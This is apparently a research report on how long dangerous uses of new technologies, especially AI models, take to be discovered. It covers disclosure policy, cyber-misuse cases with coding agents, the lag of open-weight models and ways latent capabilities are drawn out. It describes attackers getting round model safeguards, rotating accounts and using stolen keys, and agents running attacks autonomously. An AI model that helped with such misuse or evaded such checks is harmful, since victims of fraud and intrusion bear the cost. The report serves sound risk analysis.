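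Gilli and Gilli then used the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army to measure how much each group stood to gain from suicide bombing. With this measure added, the effect of age was no longer significant in seven of nine statistical models. Horowitz objects that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations. His objection is fair, but it does not fix the problems with his own measure of age.

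They do accept that organisational demands slow the spread of drone warfare. Armed consumer drones are cheap and require little organisational change, and their quick spread fits that view, so the theory is plausible for some technologies even if it fails for suicide bombing. It mainly helps to explain the wait between first use and common use, because a group has to know about a tactic before it can decide whether to adopt it.

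### Do warnings help attackers?

Publicity can lengthen or shorten the delay before a dangerous use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) uses the term "information hazard" for true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may be specific data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, or the general idea that such a bomb is possible. Drawing attention to a danger can add to the risk even if everything about it is already public. There are so many ways to do harm that an attacker has to search for effective ones, and public discussion of the worst dangers makes the search easier.

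In the simple model, a warning increases the share of people who try, but it may also help defenders reduce the chance that each try succeeds. If a warning triples the number of tries and defenders halve the chance of success, the discovery rate rises by 50 per cent. If they cut the chance by 80 per cent, the rate falls by 40 per cent. The effect also depends on timing, since defenders may need months or years to prepare. Bostrom is expressing a hope, not reporting a finding, when he writes that "one likes to believe" that studying risks tends to reduce them.

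The best-known evidence that warnings can help attackers comes from al-Qaeda. After the American-led invasion of Afghanistan, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly belonged to the office of the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef. They contained a message about chemical and biological weapons, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. According to CTC Sentinel, he wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings that they were simple to make. Al-Qaeda's chemical and biological weapons programme began the next month.

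He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little anthrax it would take to devastate Washington, but that link is a guess. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack. If Tenet was right, the group was imitating an attack rather than responding to a warning.

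Al-Qaeda's interest may be older than either event, since the structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) also describes the ambition as longstanding and says the leaders considered acquiring such weapons an obligation years before 2001. But Osama bin Laden's statement that acquiring them was a religious duty dates from 1998, after Cohen's broadcast. The message is good evidence that warnings influenced which weapons Zawahiri pursued, but weaker evidence that al-Qaeda would have ignored such weapons without the warnings.

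Keeping quiet also has risks. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. According to Taipei Times (2018), researchers in Graz drew a similar inference from the unexplained Linux changes that preceded the announcement of the processor flaws. Silence also does not stop attackers who think of the idea themselves, as when al-Qaeda carried out suicide hijackings even though the Gore commission had said nothing about them.

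Publicity sometimes attracts more defenders than attackers. In *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, Schneier (2018) reported that researchers had found seven more attacks on processors, after several variants earlier that year. He thought they had learned where to look from the original Spectre and Meltdown flaws. Chipmakers could respond to the findings, and no sizeable criminal attack followed.

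Software maintainers now disagree about how long to keep flaws secret. RAND's 2017 study gave some support to secrecy. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that the chance of an outsider finding the same flaw in the first 90 days was under 1 per cent, but cautions that the dataset was small and possibly unusual.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they find with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that these bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (Tom's Hardware). Another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, said in the email thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that he was tempted to give up on secrecy for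 such bugs. Bachmeyer (2026) quotes a participant in the same discussion who called publishing the reports absurd, because it would put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

The maintainers also wanted relief from the many duplicate reports they were receiving, so convenience may have influenced them. The bugs reported more than once are presumably the ones that current tools find most easily, and harder ones may stay secret for longer.

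The best policy depends on whether defenders can repair a flaw before somebody else finds it. At RAND's rediscovery rate, a team that needs 90 days for a repair could keep the flaw secret with little risk. If others find the flaw on the same day, secrecy mostly keeps users from protecting themselves.

A chemical or biological danger may have no fix, so a public warning can help attackers for years. But officials can tell hospitals and police what to prepare for without announcing on television that such weapons are easy to make. Zawahiri repeated in his message that they were easy to make, but the failure of his own programme suggests that this was wrong.

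## How quickly have AI models been misused, and is that faster than before?

Al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme failed partly because it lacked skilled people. AI models can give unskilled people some of the skill they lack, and anyone with an internet connection can use one, so we might expect people to misuse AI sooner than they misused chlorine or aeroplanes. In the nine cases dated here, the median delay between a capability's appearance and its first misuse is ten months. However, several of those dates are debatable, and the list has some of the same biases as the list of older technologies.

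### Faked images and voices

In June 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal published a way to generate realistic images by training two neural networks against each other. One makes images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. About three and a half years later, in late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in.

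The 2014 paper is a rough starting point, however, because the Reddit user's program seems to have used a different kind of network, the autoencoder, which compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. Autoencoders go back to the 1980s, but they could not have produced convincing videos without the cheap graphics processors and free software of the 2010s.

Common use followed quickly. In January 2018 someone released a free program that let people swap faces without writing code. A larger wave came years later with "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that incidents surged as these apps became easier to find online, although the capability was not new. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls.

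Criminals seem to have taken about two years to use voice cloning for fraud. In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated software that imitated a voice from one minute of recording, and warned on its website that people could use it for fraud. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a caller he took for his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software, but the public evidence is mostly that the victim recognised his boss's accent and intonation. A good human mimic could also have imitated those, so the first real case may have come later.

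The company ElevenLabs opened a good voice generator to everyone in January 2023. About a week later, by the end of the month, people on the forum 4chan were using it to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things.

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, was the first powerful image model with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter it. By June 2023, researchers at Stanford University and the child-protection charity Thorn had reported that offenders used such models to make sexual images of children. That October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported that users of a single dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The first report came ten months after the model's release, but the misuse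 could have begun earlier because offenders share these images in private.

British law already covered such images, because Parliament had extended its ban on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. The law therefore described this misuse 28 years before the capability existed. Lawmakers were slower to protect adults. Virginia, one of the first places to act, outlawed the malicious sharing of faked nude images in 2019, and a US federal law followed in 2025.

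### Chatbots and coding agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports that Hoffmann draws on, has an entry dated 21 December, three weeks later, about criminals using ChatGPT to write malware. But OpenAI had offered developers Codex, a model that wrote computer code, since August 2021, and the delay counted from then is 16 months. The three weeks are counted from when the capability became easy to get, much like the six years between liquefied chlorine and the gas attack at Ypres.

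In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using ChatGPT for phishing and other purposes. Nobody outside the companies can say when the hackers started.

A coding agent is a program in which a model writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. Anthropic released a preview of one, Claude Code, in February 2025. In July a criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish the data. In September Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it carry out many stages of the attack by itself. They broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several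 countries.

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported the first malware it had seen that calls a language model while running. Some of these programs called the model to disguise their own code.

### An exploit that Google thinks AI built

A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the defender does not know about. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first one that its analysts believed criminals had developed with AI. It was a short program to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computers. Several criminal groups had planned to use it on a large scale.

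Google's analysts had "high confidence" that a model had helped find the flaw and write the attack. The attack code contained long teaching-style comments, a textbook layout and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. The type of flaw supports Google's view somewhat. The tool's programmer had added an exception that contradicted the security check, and language models are better at finding such contradictions than older testing software, which looks mainly for crashes. Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini.

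It is unclear whether the exploit counts as a first use, because the definition used here includes failed attempts but not preparation alone, and the criminals may have only prepared. Google thought its warning to the tool's maker may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them.

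Defenders had the capability first. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, so the criminals were at most 18 months behind.

The table gives the delays in months. "By" marks the date of a report where the use itself must have begun earlier.

| Dangerous use | Appearance | First use | Delay |
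|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped pornography | Generative method, June 2014 | Late 2017 | About 42 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Lyrebird, April 2017 | March 2019 | 23 |
| Sexual images of children | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | By June 2023 | 10 or less |
| Malware written with a chatbot | ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2022 | Under 1 |
| State hackers' use of a chatbot | ChatGPT, November 2022 | By February 2024 | 14 or less |
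| Hateful speech in celebrities' voices | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | January 2023 | Under 1 |
| Zero-day exploit | Big Sleep, November 2024 | By May 2026 | 18 or less |
| Extortion with a coding agent | Claude Code, February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 |
| Espionage with a coding agent | Claude Code, February 2025 | September 2025 | 7 |

People had recognised most of these dangers beforehand. In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of automated hacking and of synthetic speech for impersonation. The hacking warning came roughly five to seven years before the tools that criminals and spies eventually used. Nobody had to discover these uses after the models came out, so the short delays mostly measure how quickly people adopted a new tool for something they already wanted to do.

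### What Anthropic saw in 832 accounts

Single cases cannot show how common misuse is or how it is changing. Guru and colleagues' study, which Anthropic published in June 2026, covers 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators identified and the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but the study includes only those whose activity the company knew in enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

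Most of the 832 account holders wanted help preparing attacks. Two thirds used Claude to develop malware, and more than half used it to disguise files or evade security software. Only 54 used it to move between machines in a network they had already entered. Four fifths misused Claude Code, which had been available for only about a week when the study period began.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. More people were asking for help with tasks inside live networks, such as finding accounts to take over or copying data out automatically.

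Better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at spotting dangerous users, the share would go up even if the users had not changed. Anthropic also released stronger models during the year, which could raise the scores of people who kept making the same requests. In that case, the danger would have increased even though what people were trying to do had not changed. The scores also measure how much concern a case deserves, not whether the attack worked.

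A person's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. This suggests that AI models may make up for missing skill. In the simple model of discovery, that would weaken the old protection that people who want to do harm seldom know how. It doesn't remove that protection, because a high score can come from an attack that never succeeded.

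Anthropic cannot see most of the evidence needed to answer this question. It has no record of people who misused Claude without being caught, or of those who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own computer. Guru and colleagues discuss the case of someone who builds working malware with Claude but leaves no sign of having deployed it. Anthropic would then know that the malware exists, but not whether it had any victims.

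Account records also don't always show who is using a model. Google's May 2026 report describes a trade in anonymous access to models, with software that signs up for new accounts and rotates between them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes an extortion gang that used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key came from one of the gang's victims, so anyone checking only the account's registered owner would have suspected that victim.

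The September report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, which Anthropic chose because they were notable. By then, every type of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the method of the 2025 espionage campaign, in which an agent runs most of the attack. A Russian espionage group had set up agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. In another case, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

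The method therefore went from first detection to use by many kinds of people in less than a year. Aerial bombing took about three years to go from Gavotti's four small bombs to regular raids on cities, and that needed a world war and factories.

### How much time restricted access buys

Developers of closed models can monitor users, refuse requests and ban accounts. These safeguards can't prevent misuse once somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model. The time open models take to reach a given level of ability is therefore a rough upper limit on how long these safeguards alone can hold back uses that require it.

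In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert with ten years' experience. The best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, in February. The second kind was a simulated attack on a company network. One such attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got about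 as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier, in November 2025.

The result depends on the model as well as the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model tested, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at cyberattacks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open models' abilities, so the gap may be slightly smaller than measured.

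AISI cautions that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that July, provided an early test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. On the same 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. In a test of writing attacks on a web browser component, the leading models gained full control in about 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

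Averages can hide occasional successes, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern on another test. Every publicly tested model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some of the test's problems in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so by the middle of the year. Irregular's researchers think the strongest closed models are still clearly better at sustaining a long operation.

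The delay to misuse can be shorter than the gap, because people steal access to closed models or get around their safeguards. It can be longer, because someone still has to decide to misuse the open model and set it up. Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. But Fable reached the general public only in June 2026, so cases up to August could only show misuse from its first three months.

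### The case that the delay has shrunk

In the simple model, the discovery rate rises with the number of people who have access and the number of attempts, and AI increases both. A chemist who wanted to test Doughty's shell would have needed a gun, a field and some liquid chlorine. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The cheaper attempts get less far, but for some purposes the number of attempts may matter more.

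Attackers also share what works. Anthropic notes that anyone can download software that reproduces much of the set-up behind the 2025 espionage campaign. Google's analysts saw hackers trying an add-on that supplies a model with lessons from more than 85,000 past software flaws. A hacker can copy a program in seconds, whereas an army that wanted to copy the attack at Ypres had to build up its own stock of gas and train its own troops.

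The most important difference may be that AI models, unlike chlorine, can help people search for dangerous uses. Google's May report describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's researchers in September described attackers whose AI agents took over a cloud system, then planned, built and ran a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November the researchers had found a system that exploited already-patched flaws without human input.

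The six hours show how fast an attack can go, but they are weak evidence of how long people take to think of a new one, because stealing credentials is an old crime. Better evidence of faster discovery would be a harmful use that no human had written down before a model or its users found it, and none of the nine cases is like that.

### The case that it has not

The older cases can help check how much of the difference could be due to right truncation, the omission of misuses that haven't happened yet. In the ten older cases with a separate date for when the capability became easy to obtain, the median wait from that date to first misuse was four years, compared with ten months for AI. This is a fairer comparison than the 27 years from when the capability first appeared, because most of the AI dates are release dates.

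ChatGPT is now four years old. Only five of the ten older dangerous uses were carried out within four years of the capability becoming easy to get: mustard gas, radio jamming, radio interception, bombing from aeroplanes and the atomic bomb. Their median delay was one year. A list made after four years would have missed chlorine, tabun, the V agents and both uses of airliners.

A delay of one year is practically the same as one of ten months, since most of the older dates are accurate only to the year. Truncation could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent fall from four years. The comparison rests on very few cases and cannot rule out a real change, but the short AI delays are about what one would see if nothing had changed and the slower half of the dangerous uses had not yet appeared.

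Another objection is that most AI misuse only speeds up old crimes. In February 2026, three months before its zero-day report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists gain "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". These groups used Gemini to research targets, translate messages, fix code and write more convincing phishing emails. If a gang that already sends phishing emails starts writing them with a chatbot, it is using a new tool for a crime that began decades ago, so the date it switched doesn't show how long a new dangerous use took to be discovered.

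This objection is strong against the claim that people now discover dangerous uses faster, but it is less reassuring about harm, because committing an old crime faster can do a great deal of damage. It also quickly became outdated. By the end of September, the same group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) had concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace at which people find and exploit software flaws.

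### Does use spread slowly whatever the capability?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades, as electricity did. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, they separate three stages: invention produces a new model, innovation turns it into a useful tool, and diffusion spreads its use. In his slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it will be useful.

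Applied to misuse, the argument would be that turning a model that can run an attack into a tool that criminals use takes further work. Guru and colleagues' study offers some support. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum risk score but used only 30 techniques from the catalogue. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group stood out because it had built software around the model to link the steps together. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, building that software was innovation, which most of the other attackers had not done.

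But slow diffusion, like the adoption lags of older technologies, is weak evidence about how soon the first person will misuse a new capability. Criminals don't have to train staff, protect patients or satisfy regulators, as a hospital adopting AI does. Slow diffusion is better evidence about when misuse will become common, but autonomous attacks spread in under a year, which suggests that hackers are unusually quick adopters. They already work with software and can use other people's finished tools for free.

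The two men do not claim that AI will have small effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, acknowledges this but suggests that they still understate AI's impact.

They also question how well anyone can foresee misuse. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later essay, notes that many people had expected AI to be used to manipulate elections soon, which had not happened, while the harms of AI companions surprised most observers. Those harms are mostly unintended, so this report doesn't count them as dangerous uses, but the example resembles the history of encryption in the 1980s, when officials worried about one use of the technology and a different one emerged. The point about elections may not hold for long, since Google's May report already describes a pro-Russian campaign that seems to have cloned the voices of real journalists.

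### Capability and recorded harm

Hoffmann concludes that, so far, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". If so, a model's test scores are probably a poor way to predict its misuse. She studied more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, sorted them by how the harm came about, and checked her categories on a random sample of 200. AI failures, such as errors and biased results, played a part in 89 of the 200. Many of the systems involved did only one job, such as recognising faces or setting work schedules.

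Hoffmann's finding rests on examples of this kind, not on a calculated correlation, and there are good reasons not to apply it to deliberate misuse. A wrongful arrest caused by faulty face recognition is a serious harm, but nobody intended it, and a more capable system might have prevented it. The database also counts incidents without weighting them by severity, so a fake photograph and an attack on a power grid would each count once. It relies on journalists, who miss secret operations. In 48 of the 200 cases, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one on purpose.

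The finding does hold for some kinds of misuse. Nudify apps need only modest image models. Google's May report describes Android spyware, first identified by the security firm ESET, that used one of the smallest and cheapest versions of Gemini to work out where to tap on a victim's screen. A government that monitored only the most powerful models would miss most of the harm from crimes like these.

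The argument holds up less well for attacks that are hard to carry out. No open model had finished AISI's 32-step network before Kimi K3, so until mid-2026 an attacker who needed that ability had to use a closed model. Hoffmann also published in October 2025, six months before the two closed models whose gains in cyber ability were among the largest AISI had seen. Their developers restricted or guarded them closely, so a lack of recorded harm from them could be due to those precautions as much as to any weak link between capability and harm.

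## How much can a released model do that nobody has yet found?

The delays for AI models are mostly counted from release dates, even though people keep finding new abilities in models that have been available for months or years. In 2026, researchers more than tripled the length of the hacking tasks that one model could handle, largely by letting it work for longer. Nobody can directly measure how much remains undiscovered, but gains like this give some idea of how much initial testing can miss.

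### Why a model's makers do not know what it can do

Programmers write a spreadsheet program from a list of functions, but a language model gains its abilities through training, without any such list. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Many abilities help with this, such as arithmetic, which helps the model predict the last line of a worked sum. Training strengthens whatever abilities improve the predictions, and nobody keeps a record of which abilities those were.

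This first stage produces a base model. Developers then train it further, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. In this second stage, called post-training, developers again specify the results they want but not how the model should get them.

A base model continues text plausibly, so it may give a bad answer just because bad answers are common in its training data. A tiny change can sometimes prevent this. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest, which brought its reasoning close to the level of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For the open model Qwen3, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one such opening is the word "Alright", which nobody would have thought to list as a way to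 make a model better at mathematics. These cues work because of associations in the training data, and once the researchers had replaced a cue with an arbitrary token in that data, the new token could have the same effect.

The wording of a question also matters. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several wordings of each question and found that they often failed the original but answered at least one paraphrase correctly. Some of this may be luck, since five random guesses at a question with four options have a 76 per cent chance of including the right answer. Rewording made the most difference for mid-range models and less for the strongest, so it may uncover less as models improve.

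### Better prompts and added tools

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They showed a model a few problems solved step by step, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. This raised the scores of existing models, including GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to developers since 2020. The ability had therefore gone undiscovered for about a year and a half, unless somebody found it earlier without publishing.

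Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared this technique with others like it. Since ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a reading test are hard to compare, they converted each gain into computing power:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*.
2. Apply the technique and measure the score again.
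3. Estimate the amount *C′* that developers would have needed to reach the higher score by training alone.
4. Divide *C′* by *C* to get the compute-equivalent gain.

Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. The table shows a few, with the cost of any extra training as a share of the original training cost.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training | Running cost |
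|---|---|---|---|
| Working step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

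With a calculator and the other tools, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did better on maths than GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues took all their results from other papers, which tend to report techniques that worked. Most gains also apply to a narrow range of tasks, whereas more training usually helps with nearly everything. A model that does arithmetic correctly with a calculator has also gained a tool, so it is hard to call its new accuracy latent.

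The survey is more persuasive about who can make such discoveries. It put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Extra training typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training (under $500,000 for GPT-4) and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent (under $5,000). A great many organisations that could not afford to train such a model could therefore afford to improve one. In the simple model of discovery, that raises the number of people with access.

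Developers have since built many of these techniques into their products. Models now commonly work step by step without being asked, so the ability Wei's team uncovered is no longer hidden. Davidson and colleagues also noted that techniques often work only once models are large enough. A prompt that did nothing in an earlier model may therefore be worth trying again on a larger one.

### More time to work

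Letting a model work for longer takes no ingenuity. In 2026 Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how well models carry out cyberattacks, using 291 tasks and time estimates calibrated by ten security professionals. For each model it reported a 50 per cent task length, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers estimate this by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

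With a budget of two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a task length of 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it had a task length of 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's estimate that task lengths have doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. At that rate, the bigger budget was worth about ten months of progress:

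log₂(10.5 / 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months

The 10.5-hour figure is less precise than it looks, however. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says the researchers re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed. A second try helps even with the same token budget. If a model completes a task half the time, retrying after each failure raises its success rate to 75 per cent. The longest tasks in the summary would also take an expert only 6.8 hours, so the figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the data. The bigger budget probably helped a lot, but how much is uncertain.

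Better evidence comes from AISI and Irregular, which gave models released in or before November 2025 far larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens and provided a tool that condensed the record of earlier work so the model could keep going. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The newer models made much better use of the extra tokens. Older ones tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes, so a short test missed less of what they could do.

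Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. Each doubling costs twice as much as the last, but the amounts are still small for one attacker. At the 50-million limit, AISI's average run cost around $10 and its most expensive less than $60.

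In a separate comparison of seven models on simulated networks, AISI found that letting the models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill. Some published scores are low by design. For example, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on one set of tasks. Without that limit, the latest models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

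Extra time does not always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger token budget made almost no difference to one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. On an easier set, nearly all of the tested models' successes came within 2.5 million tokens. The largest budget was 5 million, so gains beyond that are possible. AISI mentions results from the independent evaluator METR suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. Extra time probably helps most when a model can already do each step of a task but needs to string many of them together.

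### A little further training

Some abilities appear only after more training, though a small amount can be enough. In early 2025 a team that included Zitong Yang of Stanford University trained an existing open model on 1,000 worked problems. The model then beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics. A thousand problems cannot contain all the mathematics needed, so the model must have learned most of it during its original training. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) discusses such results under the heading "pretraining as the foundation of capability". But a stronger Google model generated the worked solutions, so the smaller model may also have learned something new from them.

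Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tested how few parameters they could train and still improve a model's performance. In the best cases, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered half of the improvement that came from training every parameter. Training thousands or tens of thousands could recover 95 per cent. A hundred parameters at 16 bits each hold 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That seems too little to teach a model a subject, but it could easily be enough to select which of its existing abilities it uses.

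*Bits That Count* turns this idea into a test that could tell the two cases apart. It uses a measure called excess description length, whose theory *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out:

excess description length = bits needed to encode the answers while the model is learning − bits the trained model would need

The better a model predicts an answer, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. Suppose a model gets 1,000 yes-or-no questions and starts by guessing blindly, so that each answer initially takes one bit. If a single example is enough for it to get all the others right, the total is about one bit. If the number of bits per answer falls steadily to zero over the whole set, the total is about 500 bits. In the experiments, drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one, and sometimes a single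 example was enough.

The measure can mislead early in training, when a model may only be learning how to format its answers. It also requires training examples of the ability being tested, so researchers can use it to measure how well hidden a suspected ability is, but not to find abilities they don't already suspect.

### Drawn out or created?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that base models already have or creates new ones. Much of the evidence comes from asking a base model the same question many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, then

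chance of at least one success in *k* tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 5 per cent of tries will probably fail on any single try, but it has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 64. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model, which had not had reinforcement learning, solved all 29 within 64 tries. *NeuReasoner* (2026) reviews similar findings and concludes that the base model "is smarter than it appears". The evidence is strong for easy problems but weaker for hard ones, and a correct final answer does not prove that the reasoning was correct.

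On the other side, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity during reinforcement learning and found 13 patterns that had no measurable link to reasoning at first but a clear one by the end. This is evidence of something new inside the model, but it does not show that the base model could not have solved the same problems if given many tries.

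*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple steps lets a model build long chains of reasoning it could not produce before. If a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve about one such problem in a million. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve 36 per cent of them, even though none of the steps is new to it.

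*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a criterion for deciding whether training has elicited a capability or created one. It defines a model's "accessible support" as everything the model can produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Whatever the training method is called, it counts as elicitation if it makes behaviour within that set more common, and as creation if it enlarges the set.

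Their mathematics shows why elicitation can look like creation. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving far from the base model. The ideal result is then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

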